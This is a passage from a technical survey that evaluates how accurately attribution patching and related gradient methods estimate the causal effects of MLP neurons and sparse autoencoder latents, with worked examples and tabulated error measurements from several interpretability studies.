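GIM matches or beats every other gradient method in all six settings in the table. Its advantage disappears on CMD, where GIM and EAP-IG both average 0.07 across all 11 of Edin and colleagues' settings, compared with 0.08 for attribution patching. The five-step Hessian correction beats attribution patching and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six settings.

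A method can have a high CPR without estimating isolated effects well. Exact patching has no approximation error, yet on multiple choice in Qwen2.5-0.5B it scores about a third as much as GIM. The five-step correction should give nearly the same circuits as exact patching, but on indirect objects in the same model it scores 1.76 and exact patching scores 1.21. Differences in set-up between the two papers may explain part of that gap. CPR also gives little information about small circuits, since those with fewer than 5% of the edges cover only a twentieth of the range of $k$. Comparisons between neurons and latents depend mostly on circuits of that size.

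### Tests on neurons and latents

Most of these experiments used attention heads, edges or whole layers. Zhang and Wang recommend the five-step correction for pre-activation neurons, but the error reductions they cite come from the one-step version. The table covers experiments by Kramár et al., Hanna et al., Edin et al., Rezaei Jafari et al., Venhoff et al., and Zhang and Wang. It leaves out Guided-AP, which learns the errors from a few exact patches. "Exact patching" means the researchers compared individual scores with exact effects, and "circuit faithfulness" means they tested only the resulting circuits.

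| Correction | Test on neurons | Test on SAE latents | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtP* | Exact patching | None | Neurons only |
| Integrated gradients, one unit at a time | None | None | Neither |
| Integrated gradients, one sublayer at a time | Circuit faithfulness | Circuit faithfulness | Both |
| EAP-IG | None | None | Neither |
| Average of clean and corrupted gradients | None | None | Neither |
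| Hessian correction, one step | Exact patching | Exact patching | Both |
| Hessian correction, several steps | None | None | Neither |
| RelP | Circuit faithfulness | Circuit faithfulness | Both |
| GIM | Exact patching | None | Neurons only |

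## How accurate the estimate is for neurons

How accurately attribution patching estimates a neuron's effect depends most on where the researcher reads its activation. In an ordinary MLP, the exact effect of patching is the same before and after the activation function, but the two gradient estimates can differ greatly and sometimes have opposite signs.

### Before or after the activation function

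Let $z$ be the pre-activation, $\delta_z$ its patch step, $f$ the activation function and $G'$ the slope of the metric with respect to the post-activation. The two estimates are

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{pre}} = G'\,f'(z)\,\delta_z, \qquad \hat{\Delta}_{\text{post}} = G'\,\big[f(z+\delta_z)-f(z)\big].$$

The pre-activation estimate replaces $f$ with a straight line. The post-activation estimate uses the exact change in the neuron's output, which the researcher already has from the two forward passes. AtP* makes a similar improvement for queries by recomputing the softmax, but for neurons the improvement takes no extra compute.

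The table compares the true change in a neuron's output with the change that the slope at the starting point predicts.

| Pre-activation, before and after | GeLU, exact | GeLU, from slope | ReLU, exact | ReLU, from slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | +2.00 | −0.34 | +2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 to −2 | −2.00 | −4.34 | −2.00 | −4.00 |
| 1 to 1.5 | +0.56 | +0.54 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

Suppose each unit of the neuron's output adds 0.1 to the logit difference. Switching the neuron on, as in the first row, raises the logit difference by 0.20. The post-activation estimate is also 0.20, but the pre-activation estimate is −0.034 because it extends GeLU's slight downward slope at −2 in a straight line and leaves out the rise that follows. With ReLU, the slope at −2 is zero, so the pre-activation estimate is zero and the neuron becomes a false negative. When the neuron is switched off, the pre-activation estimate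 is about twice the true effect. Both estimates are good only for the small patch in the last row, which stays on one side of the bend.

Zhang and Wang compared both kinds of estimate with exact patches on factual prompts with one token replaced at random. The table gives the median relative error over neurons and prompts.

| Model | Pre-activation | Post-activation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32.8% | – |
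| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 4.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 6.2% |

Sampling error can't explain gaps this large. The 95% intervals for Pythia-410M are 31.1–39.3% and 3.7–4.9%, and each Pythia-2.8B median is calculated from 27,393 neuron–prompt pairs.

They also tested 128 neurons from the last layer of Pythia-410M, where only the final layer normalisation and the output matrix lie between the neuron and the logits. The median pre-activation error was still 33% when the metric was a single logit. With so little network downstream, most of that error must come from GeLU itself, which is further evidence against their conclusion that the downstream network dominates. The error rose to 39% for the logit difference and 41% for the log probability, so the choice of metric changed it by about 8 percentage points, compared with about 30 for the choice of reading point.

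The small error that remains after the activation function is harder to explain. The Hessian correction, which adjusts for curvature and worked well for attention heads, removed only 7% of it in Pythia-410M and 2% in Pythia-2.8B. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the neurons being nearly linear after the activation function. That explains why the error is small, but not why the correction removes so little of it. One possible cause is numerical rounding, since a single neuron's effect is tiny and Zhang and Wang kept only the gradients in full 32-bit precision. Another is that a batched correction adds cross terms from other neurons, which could outweigh a neuron's own slight curvature. If rounding is the main cause, the figures of 4 and 6% overstate the error of the gradient approximation.

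A low median error also doesn't rule out a few serious mistakes. Kramár and colleagues read neurons after the activation function and found that attribution patching ranked some important ones in Pythia-12B far too low.

### How researchers check neuron scores

Recent studies tend to measure neurons' activations after the nonlinearity and to check the chosen neurons by intervention. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia models. They scored every neuron after GeLU with RelP and treated the scores as hypotheses, which they tested by intervening on the top $k$ neurons together. They either set these neurons to their average values or swapped in their values from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. In the final version of Pythia-1B, 18 neurons and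 one attention head carried most of the agreement signal.

Their RelP score multiplies a neuron's activation by a modified gradient, so it estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. The tests used different patches, so a neuron could rank well for one intervention and matter less for another. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) matches the estimated and tested interventions more closely. It ranks neurons by the estimated effect of freezing each one while another part of the model is patched, then freezes the top $k$ on new examples and compares the result with freezing $k$ random neurons.

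Checks like these can expose false positives, but a false negative never enters the tested set.

### Gated MLPs

Many recent models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, use gated MLPs. Each neuron in such a model has two inputs from the residual stream, a gate value $g$ and a second value $u$, and its output is their product after the gate has passed through an activation function:

$$h = f(g)\,u.$$

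The function $f$ is SiLU in the SwiGLU design and GeLU in GeGLU. The rule that the exact effect doesn't depend on where the researcher patches no longer holds, because patching $g$ alone leaves $u$ unchanged. Writing $\Delta f$ and $\Delta u$ for the changes in the two factors, the full change in the neuron is

$$\Delta h = u\,\Delta f + f(g)\,\Delta u + \Delta f\,\Delta u.$$

Suppose $f$ is SiLU, and the other prompt moves $g$ from −2 to 2 and $u$ from 1 to 3. The neuron's output rises by 5.52. Patching the gate alone would raise it by 2.00, and patching $u$ alone would lower it by 0.48. These changes add up to 1.52. The remaining 4.00 comes from the last term, which appears only when both factors change. A gradient estimate through both inputs is even less accurate, predicting a fall of 0.84.

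Reading the product $h$ avoids all this because the estimate then uses the exact change of 5.52. Arora and colleagues read neurons just before the MLP's second matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, and *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* does the same in its model. Any remaining error comes from the network downstream. Gating adds curvature there because a patch changes both inputs of later gated neurons, and the product of two changing quantities has a quadratic term even if each changes linearly.

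The available measurements suggest that this extra curvature does limited harm. Zhang and Wang's median errors for attention heads were only somewhat higher in gated models than in their two smaller GeLU models, reaching 7.4% in Gemma-2-2B. But in gated models they tested only heads and whole MLP outputs. The much larger error for whole outputs is weak evidence about single neurons, because each output combines the contributions of thousands of neurons (8,960 in Qwen2.5-1.5B). Arora and colleagues judged their neuron scores by the faithfulness of the resulting circuits, which doesn't show the error of any individual score.

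### Guided-AP

More direct evidence on gated models comes from Zhang and colleagues, who patched every neuron exactly in three layers each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They did this to test Guided-AP, a method that learns the errors of attribution patching from a few exact patches. For a layer of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons, it works as follows on each prompt:

1. Compute the ordinary estimate for every neuron.
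2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw eight neurons at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 neurons exactly, subtract each estimate from the exact effect, and take the median of the 64 errors.
4. Patch another 192 neurons exactly, choosing those with the largest estimates outside the sample.
5. Use the exact effects for all 256 patched neurons, and add the median error to the estimates of the other 14,080.

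Using the median keeps outliers from distorting the correction. If five sampled errors are 0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.090, the median is 0.002 but the mean is about 0.020. Adding 0.020 to thousands of estimates that are off by about 0.002 would make nearly all of them less accurate.

The sample uses up exact patches that could have gone to neurons with large estimates. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared Guided-AP with verifying only the largest estimates for the same running time. Their metric was the logit difference. They calculated the error on a prompt by summing the absolute errors of all the neurons in a layer and dividing by the sum of the absolute exact effects. The last column of the table shows how much lower the mean absolute error was with Guided-AP than with verification alone.

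| Model and task | Ordinary estimate | Guided-AP | Reduction against verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, indirect object | 1.5% | 0.94% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 1.8% | 1.20% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B, agreement | 1.4% | 0.71% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, indirect object | above 2% | 1.34% | 24% |
| Qwen3-14B, factual | below 1% | 0.57% | 12% |
| Qwen3-14B, agreement | 1–2% | 0.58% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B, indirect object | 1–2% | 1.09% | 17% |
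| Qwen3-32B, factual | above 2% | 1.09% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B, agreement | 1–2% | 0.66% | 14% |

The Gemma errors for the ordinary estimate come from 30 of the 100 prompts per task. The Qwen ranges are inferred from the number of exact patches needed to bring the error below 1% or 2%. If none were needed, the ordinary estimate already met that target. The Qwen3-32B results use fewer prompts, with only 10 for indirect objects.

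These percentages can't be compared with the medians of 4 and 6% for Pythia, because a median of relative errors weights every neuron equally, while a ratio of sums gives almost no weight to neurons with almost no effect. The Gemma results also cover only the 10th, 20th and 30th of 42 layers, not the earliest ones, where the estimate has tended to be worst for other components. Zhang and colleagues don't specify where in the gated MLP they read each neuron, but errors this small suggest that they used the product.

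Guided-AP reaches a given accuracy faster than verification alone on some prompts but not others. On Gemma's indirect-object prompts, Guided-AP took 2 seconds to bring the average error below 1%, whereas verification alone needed 2,416 exact patches per layer and 16 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, verifying 32 neurons was enough and took less time than Guided-AP. On factual prompts, Guided-AP missed the 1% target. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

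### Large errors in a few neurons, small ones in the rest

The share of the error that comes from a few neurons depends on the task. On Gemma's agreement prompts, verifying the neurons with the largest estimates, less than 2% of the layer, removed about 35% of the total error. The same step removed 12% on indirect objects and only 6% on factual completion. Getting the error on factual completion below 1% took 5,664 exact patches, or 40% of the layer.

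When Zhang and colleagues used the mean of the 64 sampled errors instead of the median, the gain over verification fell from 17% to 5% on indirect objects and from 19% to 10% on agreement, but hardly changed on factual prompts. So a few neurons have much larger errors than the rest on indirect objects and agreement, while the errors on factual prompts are more even.

Among the remaining neurons, errors on a given prompt often have the same sign. In Gemma, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer shared a sign in 43% of cases on indirect objects, 51% on factual prompts and 47% on agreement. With 14,336 neurons, this would practically never happen if errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

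Errors for the neurons with the largest estimates don't follow the same pattern as errors for the other neurons. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the other neurons' estimates by the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, the error nearly doubled on indirect objects and on agreement, compared with making no shift. A researcher who verifies only the largest estimates therefore can't use those checks to judge the errors in the rest.

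Some of the shared error may come from the exact measurements instead of the estimates. Every exact effect is a patched logit difference minus the same unpatched one, so any rounding error in the unpatched value shifts all the effects in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by recomputing the final logits in double precision from the same internal activations. With the original shift, Guided-AP's advantage on Gemma's indirect-object prompts fell from 17% to 10%, so part of that shift was rounding in the last step. With a shift refitted to the recomputed values, the advantage was 16%, and Guided-AP also kept most of its advantage in the other settings. They didn't run the whole model in double precision, so rounding in earlier layers could still contribute.

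### Adding up thousands of small effects

A researcher who adds up the estimates to work out how much a layer's neurons contribute could get a badly wrong total, even if each estimate is accurate, when most of the errors have the same sign. Suppose the estimated effect of each of 14,336 neurons on the logit difference is off by 0.0001. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 0.01. If every error is positive, the sum is 1.4. If three quarters are positive and the rest negative, the sum is still 0.7, about 60 times the random case.

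Guided-AP's shift uses the median error, which minimizes the total absolute error, so it isn't designed for summing signed effects. Correcting a sum requires the mean error, which depends heavily on a few outliers and is hard to estimate from 64 neurons. Even an exact sum of isolated effects could differ from the layer's joint effect.

Averaging over prompts would reduce the problem only if the shared sign varied between prompts. Zhang and colleagues studied how errors recur across prompts only for attention heads, so it is unknown whether the sign varies for neurons.

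None of these experiments tested both neurons and SAE latents in the same model, on the same prompts and with the same metric. Zhang and colleagues leave sparse features to future work. Zhang and Wang tested latents only in GPT-2 Small, and they report no post-activation neuron errors for that model. A matched test looks feasible in Gemma-2-9B, for which Arora and colleagues have already used public SAEs. Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in one layer took one to two minutes per prompt, and an SAE usually has far fewer active latents to patch.

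## How accurate the estimate is for SAE latents

Researchers usually compare SAE latents with neurons by estimating their effects on the model's output. They estimate a latent's effect on latents in a later layer when they want to draw a circuit diagram. The gradient estimate of the effect on output has been good in most of the layers tested. The estimate for later latents can be badly wrong, because the effect passes through a second SAE's encoder, whose selection rule can switch latents on and off abruptly.

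### Effects on the model's output

When attribution patching estimates a latent's effect on the output, all the approximation error arises downstream of the latent, as it does for a neuron's post-activation. The encoder only supplies the latent's value on each of the two prompts, so the patch step is exact even if the latent jumps from zero to a large value between them.

Even with an SAE at every layer, the encoders have no influence on the model's output. Marks and colleagues attach SAEs to the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer of Pythia-70M, so patching an early latent changes the input to many later SAEs. But each SAE's reconstruction and error term always add up to the original vector, so in the backward pass, their code copies the gradient straight from an SAE's output to its input. When the code computes the gradients of that SAE's latents, it treats the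 error term as a constant. Otherwise, the error term would cancel the effect of any change in a latent, and every latent would have a gradient of zero.

To check the estimates, Marks and colleagues patched latents and error terms exactly on 30 prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which the model should prefer "does" to "do". Attribution patching was generally accurate but sometimes underestimated effects, mainly in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients improved those estimates considerably. The results are shown as scatter plots without an error figure or a correlation, so they can't be compared numerically with the errors for neurons.

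One possible reason for the trouble in the first MLP layer is that its SAE has only about 5 active latents per token in their statistics, compared with 69 to 160 in the other MLP layers. If five latents make up nearly the whole vector, patching one of them changes the vector a lot relative to its length, and curvature matters more for large changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the SAEs on the early residual stream have 54 to 59 active latents, not many fewer than most of the later ones.

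Zhang and Wang report numbers for public SAEs with 24,576 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, just before layers 5 and 9. They used exact patching on the latents for 50 indirect-object prompts.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents tested | 2,476 | 2,500 |
| Correlation with exact effects | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |
| Mean absolute error, attribution patching | 0.000048 | 0.000669 |
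| Mean absolute error, with Hessian correction | 0.000009 | 0.000097 |

The paper describes the SAEs as JumpReLU. This label may be a mistake, because their width and position match those of Joseph Bloom's well-known SAEs for GPT-2 Small, which use ordinary ReLU. It makes little difference here, because the activation function affects only the size of the patch step, not how accurately that size is known.

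### What a correlation of 0.9996 can hide

Even a correlation this high doesn't show whether the estimates have the right scale, and neither do the rank correlations discussed earlier. This correlation also depends almost entirely on the largest effects, which the rank correlations do not. Suppose 10 of 2,500 latents have effects of 1.0, and their estimates are exact. The other 2,490 have effects of +0.001 or −0.001, and their estimates have the right size but random signs. The correlation is still above 0.999, although the estimates are useless for more than 99% of the latents.

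A large false negative would be easier to detect from the correlation. Suppose one latent has an effect of 1.0 on every prompt and dominates the total. If the estimate were zero for a second latent on every prompt, the correlation would fall below 0.9996 once that latent's true effect exceeded about 0.03. The result is therefore reassuring for choosing the top few latents in these two layers, but it is weaker evidence about the hundreds of small effects that determine the lower part of a ranking.

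Zhang and Wang say they tested every latent with an exact effect above $10^{-8}$, but a total of exactly 2,500 latents from 50 prompts suggests that they took at most 50 per prompt and counted the same latent again on each prompt. If so, they tested far fewer than 2,500 distinct latents. If they chose each 50 by largest estimated effect, the test could not have included false negatives, meaning latents with a large exact effect but a small estimated one.

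Zhang and Wang don't give the average size of the effects, so the average errors are hard to judge. The error in layer 9 is 14 times the error in layer 5, but they say more latents have large effects in layer 9, so the relative error may be no worse. The missing effect sizes also prevent a direct comparison with the median relative errors of 4% and 6% for post-activation neurons in Pythia models.

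The Hessian correction removed more than 80% of the error for latents but at most 7% for post-activation neurons. Most of the error for latents therefore seems to come from ordinary curvature, whereas some of the measured error for neurons may come from rounding. However, the two results come from different models and prompts, and neither of the two SAE layers is early in the model, where Marks and colleagues found the estimate least accurate.

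### How an encoder breaks the estimate

An SAE's encoder computes the latents' scores, $W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$, and the selection rule then turns these scores into values. For example, a TopK SAE might keep the two largest scores. Zeroing a latent in the previous layer might lower latent B's score by 0.2 and raise latent C's by 0.3.

| Latent | Score before | Score after | Value before | Exact value after | Value predicted by gradient |
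|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| C | 2.9 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |

C overtakes B and enters the selection, so its value jumps from 0 to 3.2 while B's drops from 3.0 to 0. The gradient of C's value is zero before the patch, because a small change in its score would leave it unselected. The estimate therefore predicts no change in C and only a slight fall in B. The error is 97% as large as the actual change.

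Adding higher derivatives doesn't help, because C's second derivative is also zero at the start, so the Hessian correction adds nothing. Integrated gradients fails because the theorem behind it applies only to functions without jumps, and C's value jumps by 2.96 when C overtakes B. This happens one fifth of the way along the patch path, when both scores are 2.96. C's value then rises smoothly by another 0.24. Adding up the gradients along the path gives only this 0.24 and leaves out the jump.

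With a ReLU encoder, all three latents in the example would stay active and the estimate would be exact. A ReLU latent's score can still cross zero, but its activation doesn't jump when it does, and the error is never larger than the change in score. For example, if the score rises from −0.1 to 0.2, the gradient predicts no change, while the activation actually rises from 0 to 0.2. A JumpReLU latent that crosses its threshold jumps much like C, although it doesn't push another latent out.

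Even without jumps, a ReLU encoder can remove connections from a circuit diagram. Marks and colleagues score the connection from an early latent to a later one by multiplying two gradients, both taken on the clean prompt: the gradient of the later latent's value with respect to the early latent, and the gradient of the output with respect to the later latent's value. Suppose the clean prompt is "The teacher", the other prompt is "The teachers", and the later latent responds only to plural nouns. This latent is inactive on the clean prompt, where the ReLU's gradient is zero, so every connection into it gets a score of zero. Its own score can still be high, because its value changes between the prompts. The diagram would then show an important latent with nothing leading to it.

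### How often the selection changes

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often such switches occur in real SAEs. An attribution graph is a network diagram in which each edge gives the estimated effect of one latent on another. Li studied pairs of SAEs on the residual stream of consecutive layers in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. In the main experiments, Li scaled down each active latent in the first SAE, one at a time, at 512 positions from held-out text, and compared the predicted values in the second SAE with the exact ones.

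On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, zeroing one latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89% of cases. Pythia-70M's SAEs keep 16 of 32,768 latents, so an unselected latent nearly always scores just below the cutoff (the lowest selected score), which makes such changes common. When the selection changed, the latents that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in values. At the median, such a latent's value changed 6 to 10 times as much as its score.

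Li calls the distance between a latent's score and the point where its selection would change its margin. In the example, B and C both have margins of size 0.1. The usual attribution graph ignores margins. It predicts the change in latent $j$'s score as

$$\widehat{\Delta p}_j = \delta\,(e_j^{\mathsf T} J\,v_i),$$

where $e_j$ is latent $j$'s row in the second encoder and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the transformer block between the SAEs. It then adds this change to the values of the latents that were already active and leaves all others at zero. Li calls this the standard graph. Li's alternative, the margin graph, uses the same derivatives but adds the predicted change to every score and applies the selection rule again:

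$$\hat f^{\text{margin}} = \text{TopK}(p + \widehat{\Delta p}).$$

In the example, this gives 5.0, 0 and 3.2, all exact. Li proves that the margin graph is exact whenever the block between the SAEs is linear along the patch path. Even then, the standard graph has a relative error of at least 58% if the entering latents account for a third of the squared change in values.

The table gives median relative errors. The relative error is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the true change in values, so predicting no change would give a relative error of 1.

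| SAE pair | Standard, latent zeroed | Margin, latent zeroed | Standard, latent cut by 10% | Margin, latent cut by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 1–2 | 0.803 | 0.073 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 3–4 | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 4–5 | 0.784 | 0.106 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| TopK, Pythia-160M, layers 6–7 | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
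| TopK, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3–4 | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3–4 | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

When an intervention zeroes a latent, the standard graph is only slightly more accurate than predicting no change for TopK SAEs, while its error for the ReLU pair is about a tenth as large. Zeroing a latent moved at least one ReLU latent across zero in 69% of cases, but the latents that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The last two rows use the same model and layers, so the selection rule is the most likely reason for the gap. The two sets of SAEs also differ in training library, amount of training data and context length, which may contribute. The ReLU pair's training settings match those Marks and colleagues give for their SAEs, so this problem probably affects the connections in the circuits in their paper much less than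 it would affect connections between TopK latents.

With a 10% cut, the selection still changed in 19 to 25% of cases. The low median errors don't reflect these changes, because the selection stays the same in the typical case.

### The selection rule causes most of the error

Li also improved the derivatives without changing how the graph selects latents. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, as AtP* does for queries, lowered the standard graph's error on layers 3–4 of Pythia-70M only from 0.739 to 0.731. Selecting the latents again afterwards lowered it to 0.072. Integrated gradients also became very accurate once Li first used it to predict the scores, which change smoothly, and only then applied the selection rule.

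A researcher can't just compare the new scores with the old cutoff either, because the cutoff also changes. Li compared the predictions on three sizes of intervention (zeroing a latent, halving it and cutting it by 10%). With the results for all three combined, keeping the old cutoff gave an error of 0.516 on the same pair, compared with 0.033 for a full selection.

The margin graph's error grows when a researcher removes several latents together, because the patch step becomes longer and the curvature of the block matters more. On layers 3–4 of Pythia-70M, the error rose from 0.121 for one latent to 0.347 for two and 0.670 for all 16 active ones, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. The margin graph is also slower than the exact calculation in many cases, so anyone who needs only the next layer's values can recompute them. For 48 interventions at one position, the margin graph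 took 10.3 milliseconds on an A100 GPU, while rerunning the block took 2.9.

Li's interventions all rescale latents that were already active. Patching from another prompt can also switch on latents that were off, and it usually changes many things at once, so these percentages may not carry over to contrasting prompts. Li also defines margins for JumpReLU SAEs but didn't measure any, which is an important gap because Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2 use JumpReLU.

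### Frozen attention in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, removes the curvature between latents by changing the model. It replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but read an MLP's input and reconstruct its output from sparse latents. On each prompt, it then freezes the attention weights and the normalisation layers' scaling factors at their values from the original run.

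When attention weights and normalisation factors are frozen, each attention head takes a weighted sum of its value vectors, and normalisation divides by a fixed number. Every path from one latent's decoder to another latent's encoder is then linear. If each unit of latent $i$ adds 0.2 to the score of latent $j$, a value of 3.0 contributes exactly 0.6. This number has no approximation error for the frozen model.

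The error reappears as a difference between the frozen model and the real one. In the earlier example of a head with two keys, closing a score gap of 1 changed the attention weight by −0.23, and the gradient estimate was −0.20. With frozen attention, the predicted change is zero. Freezing therefore discards effects on attention that an ordinary gradient would estimate well, along with the saturated ones it would miss. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues try to recover these effects by explaining attention patterns separately.

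Freezing the normalisation factor introduces a similar error. In the real model, a patch that increases the norm of the residual stream makes every other contribution to it relatively smaller, but the frozen model leaves those contributions unchanged. The transcoders add another error because each one fails to reproduce part of its MLP's output. The graph includes that missing part as a constant, although a real patch would change it.

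The graph gives the exact change in the receiving latent's score within the frozen model, but the selection rule still applies, so an inactive latent becomes active only if its score crosses a threshold. Li points out that the nodes of these graphs are the latents that were active before the intervention, so a latent that a patch would switch on doesn't appear in the graph.

Li's experiments use the derivatives of the whole transformer block, including those of attention and normalisation. The error figures above therefore measure how much error the selection rule adds, but not how much freezing adds.

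### Better latent values, worse output predictions

More accurate predictions of the next layer's latents should give better predictions of the model's output. Li tested this on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using prompts with a distracting noun of the opposite number, such as "The author near the cabinets". Li scaled down one latent at layer 3, predicted the resulting values at layer 4, wrote the predictions into the model and ran the remaining layers. The table gives the average error in the predicted change in logit difference, over 4,893 interventions with a noticeable true effect.

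| Latent values written into layer 4 | Reconstruction error term | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Old | 0.237 |
| Standard graph | Old | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random new latents | Old | 0.185 |
| Margin graph | Old | 0.285 |
| Exact | Old | 0.269 |

The margin graph did worse than predicting no change, but so did the exact values, which can't contain any prediction error. The cause is the reconstruction error term, which Li kept at its value from before the intervention in every row. When Li combined the exact values with the updated error term in a preliminary check, the model's output changed by the right amount, apart from rounding.

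In the TopK example, B falls by 3.0 and C rises by 3.2. If their decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1, this swap moves the reconstruction by a distance of 4.4. The activation vector may have moved by only a small fraction of that, since the scores changed by only 0.2 and 0.3. In that case, the error term must have moved almost as far in the opposite direction, because the vector is the sum of the reconstruction and the error term. Keeping the old error term omits this compensation. The standard graph predicts no swap, so less compensation is needed and its wrong values cause less error.

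In the real SAEs, the latents that entered or left the selection moved the reconstruction 1.25 to 1.72 times as far as the whole activation vector moved, compared with only 0.045 times for the ReLU pair. Li's result therefore shows that TopK latent values are a poor guide to the output unless the error term changes with them. It is not a reason to prefer the standard graph for finding which latents a patch switches on. Li tested only one pair of SAEs, and only one task because Pythia-70M did too poorly on the other planned task, which involved repeating a sequence of words.

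The same problem accumulates over layers. Li also predicted latents two layers later by passing the predicted middle-layer values through the next block. The median error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Using the exact middle-layer values still gave an error of 0.996. Passing the predicted change through both blocks as an activation vector, and using an encoder only at the end, reduced the error to 0.053. A long chain of latent-to-latent effects can therefore predict the final latents incorrectly even when every intermediate latent value is correct.

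### The reconstruction error term as a unit

An attribution patching study that includes SAE latents also has to score the error term. The error term can move the activation vector in any direction, whereas a latent moves it along one fixed direction. The error term's patch step combines everything the SAE failed to capture, so the estimate's relative error could be large if the step is long.

An error term's share of the activation vector is a poor guide to its share of a change in the vector, so the step can be longer than the first share suggests. In the ReLU pair that Li tested, the error term accounts for 17 to 22% of the variance, which corresponds to roughly 42 to 47% of the vector's typical distance from its mean. But for the same pair, the reconstruction moved only 0.64 times as far as the activation vector at the median, and at an angle of about 53 degrees to it, which implies that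 the error term moved about 0.8 times as far as the whole vector.

TopK SAEs are worse in this respect. When the selection changed, the reconstruction moved 1.41 to 1.82 times as far as the vector, at an angle of at least 60 degrees to the vector's movement. To make up the difference, the error term must have moved at least 1.25 times as far as the vector. Both calculations combine medians, so they are approximate. Patching the error term alone would then be a bigger intervention than patching the entire vector, because that also includes the latents' compensating changes.

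Attribution patching had median errors above 40% for whole residual-stream vectors, and Zhang and Wang still found errors of about 14% after applying the Hessian correction. Estimates for SAE error terms could be off by a similar amount, or by less if the model is less sensitive to what an SAE leaves out than to the directions it captures.

The direct evidence is more favourable. Marks and colleagues included error terms in their scatter plots and found attribution patching accurate for them too, outside the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. However, they used contrasting prompts instead of Li's small interventions on one latent. When many latents change at once, the change in the error term may be a smaller share of the total. They also report no separate figures for error terms, so a few poor estimates would be easy to overlook among thousands of good ones for latents. They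 used integrated gradients, which should help in either case.

Researchers can patch the SAE error terms exactly instead of estimating their effects, because there are few of them. Marks and colleagues use 19 SAEs in Pythia-70M, including one on the token embeddings, so a seven-token prompt has 133 error terms, and patching them all exactly takes 133 forward passes. The latents are too numerous to patch one by one, but outside the earliest layers their estimates are more trustworthy than those for the error terms.

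## How unequal errors can bias a comparison

How far unequal errors shift the gap between neurons and latents depends on what a study compares and how it uses the scores.

### Defining the bias

Let $Q$ be the result that a study compares, such as the faithfulness of a circuit of 100 units. Write $\hat{Q}$ for the result when attribution patching scores the units and $Q$ for the result when exact patching does, with subscripts $L$ for latents and $N$ for neurons. The bias is the gap under the estimate minus the gap under exact patching:

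$$B = (\hat{Q}_L - \hat{Q}_N) - (Q_L - Q_N) = (\hat{Q}_L - Q_L) - (\hat{Q}_N - Q_N).$$

Suppose the circuits selected by attribution patching have a faithfulness of 0.80 for latents and 0.55 for neurons, while those selected by exact patching have 0.84 and 0.79. Latents' lead is 0.25 with attribution patching but only 0.05 with exact patching, so attribution patching biases the comparison by 0.20 in favour of latents. If exact patching had found a neuron circuit with a faithfulness of 0.90, attribution patching would have wrongly ranked latents above neurons.

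The definition doesn't specify whether researchers patch units one at a time or in groups, and the two can give different answers. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate effects for individual units don't guarantee that a circuit will be faithful when a researcher intervenes on all its units together.

### What a change of basis does to the scores

Consider an MLP's output vector $x$ at one token position, which differs by $\Delta x$ between the two prompts. The neurons and the latents are two ways to divide this change:

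$$\Delta x = \sum_j \delta_j w_j = \sum_i \delta_i v_i + \Delta\varepsilon.$$

Here $\Delta\varepsilon$ is the change in the reconstruction error term. The constant terms are the same on both prompts, so they cancel. Multiplying by the gradient gives the total score in each basis:

$$\sum_j \hat{\Delta}_j = \nabla_x M\cdot\Delta x = \sum_i \hat{\Delta}_i + \nabla_x M\cdot\Delta\varepsilon.$$

The neurons' scores and the latents' scores have the same total if the latents' total includes the error term. If the neurons' scores add up to 2.0 and the error term scores 0.5, the latents' scores add up to 1.5. A researcher who left out the error term might conclude that neurons explain a third more of the behaviour, although both bases describe the same change in the same vector.

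The totals also agree for any other method that uses one set of coefficients for $x$, including RelP and integrated gradients over one sublayer. With integrated gradients, the total approaches the effect of patching the whole vector as the number of steps grows. Because the totals agree, only the way the score is spread over the units can show which basis is better.

The equality applies to one layer at a time. If a unit in layer 3 acts entirely through a unit in layer 5, both can score 0.5 for the same effect of 0.5, and adding the scores counts that effect twice. The equality also fails when the latents come from the residual stream and the neurons from an MLP, because the residual stream also carries contributions from attention and earlier layers.

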